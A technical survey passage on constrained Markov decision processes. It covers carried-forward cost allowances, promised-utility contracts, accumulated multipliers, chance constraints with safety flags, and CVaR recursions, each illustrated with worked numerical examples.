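A planner who re-solves the problem partway through can keep the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed. After any history that the policy can produce, its continuation is still optimal for the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, so re-solving with the same multiplier never yields a better plan. It may yield a different one when actions tie, so the planner must also keep the original probabilities. With a multiplier of 7/3, for example, the worker gains nothing by accepting the first job every time, but doing so raises the average to five hours. The multiplier is also specific to one starting state and one cap, as Carpentier and colleagues emphasise for policies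 obtained in this way. In Haviv's example, the cap does not bind when the process starts at $y$, so the multiplier is zero and $b$ is best. When it starts at $x$, the multiplier is high enough to remove the advantage of $b$.

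## Carrying a promised allowance forward

A multiplier puts a weight on cost, and a planner has to find a new weight for each starting state and each cap. The planner can instead carry forward an allowance, which is the expected cost that the policy may still incur from the current state onward. At each step, the planner divides what remains of the allowance among the possible next states. Once a branch has its own allowance, planning within it requires no information about the other branches.

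The past determines a running record but not how much of an allowance each next state should receive, so the decision has to include those amounts.

### The recursion and why it is exact

Let $V_t(x,b)$ be the largest expected reward from step $t$ onward, starting in state $x$, among policies whose expected cost from there is at most $b$. A decision now has two parts: an action $a$ and a function $b'$ that gives an allowance $b'(x')$ to each possible next state. The recursion is

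$$V_t(x,b) = \max_{a,\,b'} \{\, r_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x', b'(x'))] \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[b'(x')] \le b.$$

After the last step, $V_{T+1}(x,b)$ is 0 if $b \ge 0$ and $-\infty$ otherwise. The original problem, with cap $B$ and starting state $x_1$, has the value $V_1(x_1,B)$.

Two inequalities prove that the recursion is exact. First, take any policy whose expected cost from $x$ is at most $b$. It takes some action $a$, and its continuation from each next state $x'$ has some expected cost $b'(x')$. These numbers satisfy the constraint, and the continuation from $x'$ earns at most $V_{t+1}(x', b'(x'))$. Therefore, no such policy can earn more than the right-hand side of the recursion.

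Conversely, take any $a$ and $b'$ that satisfy the constraint, and from each $x'$ follow a best policy for the pair $(x', b'(x'))$. The combined policy has expected cost at most $c_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[b'(x')] \le b$, so it is lawful, and it earns exactly the right-hand side. This is the pasting argument again, and it works because the permitted tails now depend only on the state and allowance.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, prove a more general version by the same two steps. Their constraint can use other one-step measures of risk besides expectation, so expected cost is a special case. They also show how to limit the range of allowances to consider. An ordinary recursion that minimises the constrained quantity gives the smallest feasible allowance at each state. The upper limit is the largest cost that any policy could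 incur, since allowance beyond that has no effect.

Chen and Blankenship (2004), in *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*, derived optimality equations for problems with expected-value constraints. As Piunovskiy (2006) explains in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, each decision in their method consists of an action and a new threshold for each possible next state, as in the recursion above. Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, had earlier applied dynamic programming to such problems using a state that combines a probability distribution over physical states with the remaining average allowance. That state covers every branch at once, so the allowance does not have to be divided among branches.

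Piunovskiy considers the two forms almost equivalent computationally, with perhaps a small advantage for Chen and Blankenship's. He adds that dynamic programming can construct every optimal policy that depends only on the current augmented state. In his single-server queue example, there are many optimal policies under an average cap on the use of faster service, but only one under an almost-sure cap.

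### Two roads with different returns

A fair coin again sends a driver north or south. Each unit of toll now earns 3 on the north road and 1 on the south road, and the driver can pay any amount up to 2 units on either road. The average toll must not exceed 1.5.

Working backwards, we find that an allowance of $b$ is worth $3\min(b,2)$ on the north road and $\min(b,2)$ on the south road. Before the coin lands, the driver chooses allowances $b_N$ and $b_S$ with $(b_N + b_S)/2 \le 1.5$, so their sum is at most 3.

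| North allowance | South allowance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | $(6 + 0)/2 = 3$ |
| 2 | 1 | $(6 + 1)/2 = 3.5$ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $(4.5 + 1.5)/2 = 3$ |
| 1 | 2 | $(3 + 2)/2 = 2.5$ |

The best division gives the north road 2 units, which is more than the average cap, and the south road 1. A driver who replans on reaching the north road, with an allowance of 2, arrives at the same plan. The allowance has the same role as the residual cap in Haviv's example, but the recursion computes it in advance.

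Giving both roads the original cap of 1.5 is safe but loses 0.5. Someone used to running records can easily make this mistake, because subtracting the accumulated cost from the cap leaves the same remainder on both roads.

### Lotteries, shared budgets and long horizons

The recursion chooses one action and one set of allowances, so it finds the best policy that does not randomise. Chen and Feinberg (2007), in *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes*, use dynamic programming to construct such policies for discounted problems. The recursion can allow randomised policies by choosing probabilities over pairs of $a$ and $b'$ and requiring the constraint to hold on average under those probabilities.

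The three jobs involve no randomness, so without a lottery the allowance is the number of hours left, and four hours are worth 9. With a lottery, the worker can draw an allowance of five hours or two, with the same probabilities as before, and earn on average the 29/3 that the linear program gave. The worker must then keep to the allowance drawn, so that the average stays at four hours.

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, compute such lotteries from the upper edge of the graph of reward against cost, as in the three-job example, by mixing the two corners on either side of the budget. They want the operator to be able to change the cap after training, which is possible because a table over all values of $b$ holds the solution for every cap. They tested the method on simulated dialogue and driving.

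However, Carrara and colleagues attach a single next budget to each action, whichever state follows. In the two-road example, a policy that respects a shared budget in both branches earns at most 3. They define an optimal policy as one that earns the most while meeting the cap from the current state, and a policy that meets that cap can earn 3.5. Their theorem that the recursion yields an optimal policy therefore fails in this example. Giving each next state its own budget repairs the theorem.

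The two recursions also differ when the horizon is infinite and rewards and costs are discounted. Chen and Blankenship prove that theirs is a contraction, so repeated passes converge to a unique solution. Carrara and colleagues prove that theirs is never a contraction when a problem has at least two actions, though it converged in their experiments. This is probably because their recursion uses its current cost estimates to decide which choices the budget permits, so a small change in an estimate can change the result much more. When each next state has its own allowance, the permitted ways of dividing the budget do not depend on the values being estimated.

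An allowance can be any number in a range, so a program usually has to work on a grid of values. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) shows that the error bound shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

### Promised utility

Economists met the same problem in designing long-term contracts. Suppose an employer plans a worker's duties and pay over several steps, and the worker can leave at any step. The worker stays only if the expected payoff from that step onward is at least what leaving would bring. This *participation constraint* is forward-looking because whether the worker accepts today's terms depends on what the employer will do later.

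A recursion over the physical state alone gives the employer no reason to pay well later. By the last step, the worker has already done the earlier work, so the employer does best by paying as little as the worker will accept. If the worker foresees this, a promise of later pay does not motivate the earlier work. To make the promise binding, the employer has to include it in the state.

Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Contracting over Persistent Information*, describe this as the standard approach and cite a 1987 paper by Spear and Srivastava. Write $u_t(x,a)$ for the worker's payoff at a step, $w$ for the payoff that the employer has promised from now on, and $\bar u_t(x)$ for what the worker would get by leaving. The employer's recursion is

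$$W_t(x,w) = \max_{a,\,w'} \{\, r_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(x', w'(x'))] \,\}$$

subject to

$$u_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[w'(x')] \ge w \quad \text{and} \quad w'(x') \ge \bar u_{t+1}(x') \text{ for each } x'.$$

The first condition is called *promise-keeping*. The second makes the worker willing to stay whichever state comes next. If we treat the worker's payoff as a negative cost, the promise becomes an allowance with its sign reversed, and promise-keeping becomes the constraint on dividing that allowance.

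In the model that Zhao and colleagues study, the principal, who plays the employer's part, pays no wages and can reward the agent only with information about an unknown fact. The state contains the agent's belief about that fact and the payoff promised to the agent. The principal chooses which signals to send and what payoff to promise after each one. After every signal, the agent must expect at least as much from following the recommendation as from acting on the current belief alone. The agent's expected payoff, averaged over signals, must also be at least the payoff already promised. A higher promise never raises the principal's value.

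The hard part is knowing which promises an employer can keep. For a cap on cost, one ordinary recursion gives the smallest workable allowance. When each promise must also satisfy later incentive constraints, the set of workable promises must itself be computed. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, note that adding promises to the state often makes such problems intractable.

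### Accumulated multipliers as the state

Marcet and Marimon proposed an alternative in a paper first circulated in 1994 and published in 2019. In their method, the state contains a sum of multipliers instead of a promise. The derivation for one participation constraint takes four steps.

1. At each step $t$, the worker's expected payoff from then on must be at least $\bar u_t$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$ to this constraint and let it depend on the history so far. The employer's priced objective is

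$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \{\, r_t + \lambda_t (u_t + u_{t+1} + \dots + u_T - \bar u_t) \,\}.$$

2. Collect the terms in $u_t$. This payoff counts towards the constraint at step $t$ and towards every earlier one, so its total weight is $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_t$.

3. Let $\mu_t$ be the sum of the multipliers before step $t$, so that $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \lambda_t$. The objective becomes

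$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \{\, r_t + \mu_{t+1} u_t - \lambda_t \bar u_t \,\}.$$

4. Each term now involves only the current step and the accumulated sum, so the pair $(x,\mu)$ can serve as the state:

$$D_t(x,\mu) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_a \{\, r_t(x,a) + (\mu+\lambda)\,u_t(x,a) - \lambda \bar u_t + \mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}(x', \mu+\lambda)] \,\}, \qquad D_{T+1} = 0.$$

The sum $\mu$ is the weight that the employer's plan gives to the worker's payoff. It rises when the participation constraint binds and never falls, so any improvement in terms that the employer makes to keep the worker also affects later decisions. The multipliers accumulate because the participation constraint applies at every step, whereas the multiplier for a single average cap could stay fixed along the trajectory because that cap applied only once, at the start.

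This form avoids the search for workable promises, because $\mu$ can be any nonnegative number. It relies on a *saddle point*, a pair of action and multiplier where changing the action alone can't raise the value being optimised and changing the multiplier alone can't lower it. At a saddle point, maximising and minimising in either order gives the same value. A saddle point usually exists when the objective is concave and the set of permitted plans is convex, but many contracting problems don't meet these conditions.

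### When a price does not determine a promise

Even where the recursion gives the right value, it may not determine the policy. In the two-road example, the price of a unit of average toll at the best division is 1, because any extra allowance would go to the south road, where each unit adds 1 to the reward. A driver on the south road who knows only this price has no reason to prefer one toll from 0 to 2 over another. Choosing 2 would raise the average toll to 2 and break the cap, and choosing 0 would lower the expected reward to 3. The right toll is 1, which the driver can determine from the allowance but not from the price alone.

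The tie arises because reward increases linearly with the toll. On a *strictly concave* frontier, where each additional unit earns less than the one before, a price would select a single toll. Shen and colleagues credit Cole and Kubler (2012) and Marimon and Werner (2021) with pointing out that policies are hard to recover from the accumulated-multiplier recursion without strict concavity.

The promise can be recovered from the value function. Marimon and Werner relate the slopes of that function to the payoffs that the planner can promise. For the south road, the value at a price $\lambda$ is $2\max(0, 1-\lambda)$, which has a kink at $\lambda = 1$. The slope is $-2$ below the kink and 0 above it, matching the two extreme tolls. The method of Shen and colleagues builds on this relation. It follows a simulated path, tracks the promise along it, and searches at each step for a lottery that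 keeps that promise. The planner then needs the promise while carrying out the plan, but does not have to compute the full set of workable promises beforehand.

A second objection concerns non-convex problems, where a saddle point may not exist and the recursion can return a value that no ordinary contract achieves. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with two periods of pay, each between 0 and 1. The worker likes risk and values pay of $c$ at $c^2$ in the first period and $\beta c^2$ in the second, and the total must be at least 0.8. The employer wants to minimise expected pay. With $\beta = 0.95$, three versions of the problem have different answers:

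| Lotteries available | First-period pay | Second-period pay | Expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 0 | 0.894 |
| Second period only | 0 | 1 with probability 0.842, otherwise 0 | 0.842 |
| Both periods | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The min–max recursion gives the last answer, so an employer who cannot use lotteries would underestimate the contract's cost by about a tenth.

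Pavoni and co-authors showed in 2018 that the min–max equation still characterises the best multiplier bound when the problem is not convex. Shen and colleagues prove that this bound is the exact value when the planner may use what they call *ex-ante* lotteries, where each constraint has to hold only before the current draw. In the last row of the table, a worker who draws zero gets nothing in either period and would want to leave, so the contract works only if the worker commits before the draw.

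If the worker can leave after seeing the current draw, the right equation takes the maximum over actions first and the minimum over multipliers second. The multiplier can then depend on the action the lottery selected, so the constraint must hold for every action the lottery can select. These *ex-post* lotteries give the middle row. The distinction matters in their model of taxation, where ex-ante lotteries violate the taxpayer's budget constraint and so make no economic sense.

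These results hold for any finite set of actions. In the infinite-horizon problem, Shen and colleagues prove that the correct min–max value is the largest solution of the equation within a certain class of functions, so finding a solution does not establish that it is the correct one. Bloise and Siconolfi (2022) respond to the same objection by returning to promised values. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach often needs fewer assumptions about randomisation but question whether it can be made practical.

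### Demanding value and minimising cost

Lotteries do not help when a policy must not randomise. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Without randomisation, the linear program over frequencies no longer applies, and backward induction is again circular because the right toll on each road depends on the toll on the other.

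McMahan's solution exchanges the roles of reward and cost. The state carries a *demand* $v$, the expected reward that the policy must still earn. The decision-maker chooses an action and a demand for each next state, and minimises cost:

$$C_t(x,v) = \min_{a,\,v'} \{\, c_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[C_{t+1}(x', v'(x'))] \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[v'(x')] \ge v.$$

After the last step, the cost is 0 if the remaining demand is zero or less, and infinite otherwise. The answer to the original problem is the largest starting demand whose minimum cost is within the cap.

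Suppose that the driver must now use whole units of toll. The south road can meet a demand of 1 with one unit, and the north road can meet a demand of 6 with two. The largest demands at the start have these costs:

| Demand at the start | Demand on north road | Demand on south road | Minimum average toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With a cap of 1.5, the largest affordable demand is 3.5, and the plan behind it is the same as before.

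The circular dependence disappears because the cheapest way to earn a given amount from any point on one road doesn't depend on the other road. The recursion can therefore compute it for every possible demand before the demand is split at the start. An allowance removes the circular dependence in the same way, by fixing a number for each branch.

The exchange does not change the best reward. Let $V^*$ be the most reward that any policy within the cap can earn. Some policy within the cap earns $V^*$, so among policies that earn at least $V^*$, the one that uses the least of the capped quantity must also be within the cap. It therefore cannot earn more than $V^*$, so it earns exactly $V^*$ and solves the original problem.

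One advantage of demands over allowances is that they work for several kinds of cost. The method requires only that one can compute a policy's cost backwards, one step at a time, with a function that never falls when a later cost rises. An average over next states satisfies this, as does a maximum over the next states that can occur. Using the maximum turns the cap into an almost-sure constraint. If the cap of 1.5 must hold on both roads and the driver uses whole units, the best demand that can be met within the cap falls to 2, with one unit on each road. McMahan's framework also covers anytime constraints. Another advantage is that rounding the demands loses some reward but need not break the cap.

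The method does not cover limits on the probability of failure, or more than one of these constraints at once. McMahan notes that those problems are provably hard even to approximate. Even a single update is difficult when there are many next states, because choosing demands for all of them together is as hard as the knapsack problem of packing items under a limit.

### Imposing the cap again after every history

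All these recursions let one branch use more of the allowance when another uses less. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this can be the wrong objective for a system that must act safely after an unlucky observation.

In a *partially observable* problem, the decision-maker cannot see the state directly, so it uses observations to update a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. The belief replaces the state in the recursion. Ho and colleagues describe a rover that has to cross a cave through tunnel A or B. Rocks in a tunnel damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must be at most 5. Tunnel A has rocks with probability 0.5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

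Half of the time the sensor reports rocks in A, which raises their probability to 0.8 and the expected cost of A to 8. Otherwise the expected cost falls to 2. In a simplified version with these numbers, going through A whatever the sensor reports has an average cost of exactly 5 and earns 12, while committing to B at the start has the same average cost but earns 10. The best policy under the average cap therefore goes through A even after a report of rocks, although a route with a lower expected cost is open. It assigns an allowance of 8 to the bad report and 2 to the good one.

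Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Replanning after each observation doesn't prevent it. A rover that sets out for A and then reapplies the cap of 5 after a bad report will switch to B, and its expected reward is lower than if it had committed to B at the start.

Their alternative, the *recursively constrained* problem, imposes the cap after every history that the policy can produce. The expected cost of the steps already taken, plus the expected cost still to come, must be at most the original cap. Leaving out discounting, the bound for the future starts at $d = B$ and changes by

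$$d' = d - c,$$

where $c$ is the expected cost of the latest action under the belief at that time. Every observation leads to the same new bound, so the decision-maker has nothing to divide. In the cave, going through A after a bad report is no longer permitted, and the best plan is to commit to B for a reward of 10. On the two roads with divisible tolls, both branches get a bound of 1.5, so the expected reward is 3 and the driver gives up the 0.5 that came from dividing the allowance unevenly.

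In return, optimal policies again satisfy Bellman's principle, and the bound acts as a running record. Policies also no longer need to randomise, much as under an anytime constraint. The cap applies again after each action and each observation that can follow it, so every action in a random mixture meets the cap on its own, and the policy can always take the one with the highest expected reward.

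The stricter rule can also make a solvable problem infeasible. If the south road had an unavoidable toll of 2, the driver could still meet an average cap of 1.5 by spending at most 1 on the north road. No policy would satisfy the recursive rule, because the toll on the south road alone exceeds 1.5. Ho and colleagues report that in their benchmark problems, policies under the recursive rule earned rewards competitive with those under the average cap and avoided the self-destructive behaviour.

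Costs can still exceed the cap when the state is hidden. After a report that tunnel A is clear, going through it has an expected cost of 2, which satisfies the rule, but one time in five the rover encounters rocks and the cost is 10.

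## Limits on the chance of failure and on the worst outcomes

A cap on average cost does not limit how often a trajectory goes wrong, or how badly. The rover in the cave can keep its expected damage within the cap and still wreck its wheels on a particular trip. To guard against such trips, a planner can limit the probability of failure or the average cost of the worst outcomes. Both limits apply to a policy's distribution over trajectories, so a running record alone cannot enforce them. But adding the right record to the state turns each into a limit on an average, which the methods for average caps can handle.

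### The probability of staying safe

Suppose that a trajectory is safe if all its states lie in a set $A$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_A(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the indicators along a trajectory gives 1 if the trajectory is safe and 0 if it is not, so the expected product is the probability of safety. At step $t$ the planner knows the current indicator, which therefore comes out of the expectation as a factor. What remains is the probability of staying safe from the next state onward. The highest probability of staying safe from step $t$ to the end is then

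$$V_t(x) = \mathbb{1}_A(x)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x')], \qquad V_{T+1}(x) = \mathbb{1}_A(x).$$

This is a product of nonnegative factors, which backward induction can handle using only the original state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) credits the maximum-safety policy to a 2008 paper by Abate and co-authors.

For example, a drone flies two legs past a no-fly zone. On each leg, a low route costs 1 and strays into the zone with probability 5%, while a high route costs 3 and strays with probability 1%. The drone can always fly on after straying. The recursion gives the highest probability of staying out of the zone on the remaining legs, which is 0.99 before the second leg and $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$ before the first. The drone achieves this by taking the high route on both legs.

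Under a *chance constraint*, the planner minimises cost while keeping the probability that the whole trajectory is safe at or above $\alpha$. Cost and safety can each be optimised alone by a recursion on the original state, but the constrained problem cannot. For example, the drone could follow either of two policies that start with the low route. The first then always flies high, at a total cost of 4. The second flies high only if the first leg stayed clear of the zone, and otherwise flies low, at an expected cost of $1 + 0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 1 = 3.9$. Both are safe with probability $0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.9405$, because a trajectory that was unsafe on the first leg stays unsafe whatever happens on the second. The cheaper policy needs a record of whether the first leg was safe, in addition to the original state.

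One bit is enough for that. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, add a flag $z$ to the state, which starts at 1 if the first state is safe and drops to 0 for good when the trajectory leaves $A$:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t\, \mathbb{1}_A(x_{t+1}).$$

The final flag is the product of all the indicators, so the chance constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}[z_{T+1}] \ge \alpha$, a lower bound on an expectation. The multiplier method then works on the pairs $(x,z)$, with a reward of $\lambda$ at the end of every trajectory whose flag is still 1. When the method requires a mixture of two policies, Schmid and colleagues draw one at the start of the run and follow it throughout.

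If the drone needs a 92% chance of safety, the search settles on a payment of 50. Two policies tie at that value. One flies low throughout, costs 2 and is safe with probability 0.9025. The other is more careful and costs 3.9. The drone uses the more careful policy with probability 0.46, which gives an expected cost of 2.875. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same flag with a linear program.

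The flag is enough when failure means entering a bad state. If failure instead means exceeding a budget, the state must also include the running total, and these problems can be hard even to approximate.

### Reading a flag at the end or charging the first failure

The flag can also supply a cost at each step. The difference $z_t - z_{t+1}$ is 1 at the step on which the trajectory first leaves the safe set and 0 at every other step. For a trajectory that starts safe, the differences add up to

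$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (z_t - z_{t+1}) = 1 - z_{T+1},$$

and the expected sum is exactly the probability of failure. A trajectory can fail for the first time only once, so the probabilities of first failure at different steps simply add. If the drone flies low on both legs, they are 0.05 and $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, and their sum of 0.0975 matches the safety probability of 0.9025.

With a fixed number of steps, the two encodings are equivalent. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, need the cost at first failure because their problem never ends, so there is no last step at which to read a flag. The state still has to include the flag, or the program would charge for later failures as well. (If failure ends the run, the physical state already holds that information.)

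Cordiano and colleagues discount the operating cost but not the failure cost, and they add the current discount factor to the state so that one recursion can handle both. Discounting the failure cost too would loosen the constraint. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a first failure at step 100 would count as only 0.37 of a failure.

On an infinite horizon, a chance constraint may also be impossible to meet. A system that fails with probability 0.1% on every step is certain to fail eventually. Cordiano and colleagues point out that the probability of a first failure at step $t$ must shrink fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay within the permitted risk. They give an example that meets this condition, a system that settles towards a safe resting point, with random disturbances that fade as it does so.

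### Adding up the risk of each step

In 2015, Ono and co-workers capped the expected number of unsafe steps instead of using the flag. Their approach relies on *Boole's inequality*, or the union bound, which bounds the probability of any failure by the sum of the risks at each step.

For 100 independent steps with a 0.1% risk each, the bound is 10%, while the true probability of failure is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. The gap is small because two failures in one run are rare. It grows with the total risk, and it grows much faster when unsafe steps tend to occur together:

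| Situation | Sum of the step risks | Probability of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent steps at 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 independent steps at 1% | 100% | 63.4% |
| One fault, with probability 0.1%, that makes all 100 steps unsafe | 10% | 0.1% |

In the last row, a planner with a 5% limit on failure would reject a policy that fails once in a thousand runs. Schmid and colleagues (2023) call such approximations conservative, especially over long horizons. Some methods divide the permitted risk among the steps and repeatedly adjust the division, which Cordiano and colleagues say reduces the loss. This helps when one step needs more risk than another, but it does not remove the double counting.

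The double counting is useful in one way, because penalizing every unsafe step preserves the incentive to return to safety after the first one. The exact chance constraint removes that incentive, which is why the drone flew low once it had strayed. If each further minute in the no-fly zone does more harm, the planner should penalize that time separately.

### Failing on purpose

A chance constraint also gives a policy an allowance of failures, and the best policy spends it where failure pays most. Suppose that the worker with three jobs may exceed four hours on at most 10% of lists. The best plan within four hours is the second and third jobs, worth 9, and accepting all three is worth 16. The worker should therefore accept everything one time in ten, which earns

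$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 16 = 9.7.$$

The jobs take a known number of hours, so the worker overruns deliberately. The worker overruns by three hours rather than one because the constraint doesn't depend on the size of the overrun. The five-hour plan, which is worth 12, would use up the same allowed chance of overrunning and bring the average to only 9.3.

In 2023, Schmid and colleagues described such policies as "controversial". They note that when every safe action performs poorly on the objective, the optimal policy may favour actions likely to break the constraint.

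The worker can average 9.7 only by randomising. A worker who must follow one fixed plan either stays within four hours and earns at most 9, or overruns on every list. Cordiano and colleagues nevertheless claim that their search for the price ends with a single deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the permitted risk. Their proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but in the three-job problem they need not. When the price of an overrun is below 7, the worker accepts every job, so the failure probability is 1 and the search raises the price. When the price is above 7, the worker never overruns, and the search lowers it again. The search keeps switching between these two plans, and neither plan alone solves the problem.

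### Counting only the safe trajectories

Deliberate failure can make sense when failure is mild and reversible. Schmid and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, give the example of a building that is allowed to get a few degrees too warm in summer. Deliberate failure makes no sense for an aircraft, because saving fuel is of no value to the airline if the flight crashes. They therefore propose to minimise the cost of only those trajectories that end safely, while still requiring a minimum probability of safety.

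Setting the cost of every unsafe trajectory to zero would make matters worse, because a policy could then lower its expected cost by turning high-cost trajectories into failures. Schmid and colleagues instead let the planner decide, at the end of each trajectory, whether to count it. Only counted trajectories add to the cost, and only counted safe trajectories add to the required probability $\alpha$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the probability constraint, counting a safe trajectory adds its cost to the objective and subtracts $\lambda$, so the planner counts exactly the safe trajectories whose cost is less than $\lambda$. The paper's formula puts the cutoff at $\lambda(1-\alpha)$, which doesn't follow from its constraint. A policy gains nothing by making a high-cost trajectory fail if the planner already leaves it out.

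Whether to count a trajectory depends on its total cost, so the state must include the cost so far as well as the safety flag. The multiplier method then applies as before, with one extra step at the end to make that decision.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated delivery robot. It had 15 steps to reach a target in a 10-by-10 area without touching an obstacle, and random disturbances affected its position and steering. The cost was the robot's total speed, and the required probability of success was 60%. The grid had 50 by 50 positions and 225 levels of accumulated cost, and one backward pass at a fixed price took 80 to 110 seconds on a desktop computer.

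Under the standard chance constraint, the robot sometimes stayed near its starting point and made no attempt at the delivery. On the other runs it took a long, cautious route. When only safe trajectories counted, it cut closer to the obstacles and failed by accident. In the paper's opening example, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. Results from four other layouts include the cost of the failures:

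| Layout | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

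Successful runs took between 1% and 24% less effort, but the average effort over all runs rose in every layout, by as much as 27%, because the robot now spent effort on deliveries that failed. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether anyone pays for the failures. A firm that recovers and recharges its robots does, so the standard objective measures its actual expenses.

The standard method also made poor use of a looser safety requirement. In the layout with a slit, accepting more risk left the cost of successful runs unchanged and only increased the number of runs on which the robot did not move.

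Policies that are optimal under the new objective can differ in how safe they are. Schmid and colleagues give a one-step example with a required safety of 25%. One action has zero cost and always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half of the time. The standard problem has a unique solution, choosing each action with equal probability, which is safe 25% of the time. Under the new objective, always taking the second action and counting half of its successes is also optimal, and it is safe 50% of the time. A further optimisation can pick the safest of the tied policies.

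### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a one-minute overrun the same as a three-hour overrun. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) takes the size into account. For a cost $C$ and a fraction $q$, it is the average of $C$ over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. If a single outcome straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability needed to fill the fraction counts. At $q = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $q$ approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

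Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, use another name for the same quantity and start from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\text{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_s \left\{\, s + \tfrac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}[\max(C - s,\, 0)] \,\right\}.$$

Here $s$ is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. Raising $s$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $\mathbb{P}(C > s)/q$ times that amount from the second. The two effects balance when a fraction $q$ of outcomes lies above $s$. The second term is then the average excess over $s$ among those outcomes, and adding $s$ gives their average cost. The minimizing threshold is the *value-at-risk*, the smallest level that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $1 - q$.

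CVaR and value-at-risk can rank actions differently. In an example by Bäuerle and Ott, one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and the other always costs 0.5. At the 50% level, the gamble has a CVaR of 2 and a value-at-risk of 0, while both measures are 0.5 for the sure cost. The gamble is better under value-at-risk because that measure doesn't account for how far the cost goes beyond the threshold.

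### A running threshold inside and a search outside

To minimise CVaR, one has to choose a policy and a threshold. Both choices are minimisations, so their order doesn't matter, and Bäuerle and Ott put the policy on the inside. For a fixed $s$, the task is to minimise the expected excess of the total cost over $s$. That depends on the whole trajectory, but a running record repairs it. The record $y$ is the part of the threshold that remains after the costs so far:

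$$W_t(x,y) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(x',\, y - c)], \qquad W_{T+1}(x,y) = \max(-y,\, 0),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step. The outer search then looks for the $s$ that minimises $s + W_1(x_1,s)/q$.

Suppose the first cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability. After seeing it, the decision-maker chooses between a sure cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The aim is to minimise the average of the worst half of total costs, so $q = 0.5$. The last column below is $s$ plus the two expected excesses, because dividing by $q$ cancels the 0.5 probability of each first cost.

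| Threshold $s$ | Least excess after 0 | Least excess after 10 | Best choice after 10 | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10.6 | Gamble | 11.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.6 | Gamble | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.6 | Gamble | 10.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | Gamble | 10.6 |
| 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Either | 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Sure cost | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | Sure cost | 12 |

The minimum is 10.6, and the policy that achieves it gambles after a first cost of 10. The trajectories that begin with 10 are exactly the worst half, so only their average matters. The gamble raises that average from 10 to 10.6, while the sure cost would raise it to 11.

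Someone who reaches the second choice and applies the same criterion afresh will prefer the sure cost of 1, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, a 0.2 chance of 3 and a 0.3 chance of 0, averages $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. The original plan chose the gamble, so it is not time consistent. Carrying the remaining threshold forward avoids the conflict. With $s = 5$, the remaining threshold after a cost of 10 is $-5$, so every further unit of cost counts in full and the gamble is still best. Bäuerle and Ott therefore suggest that a decision-maker could express risk aversion by fixing $s$ instead of $q$, which would also make the outer search unnecessary.

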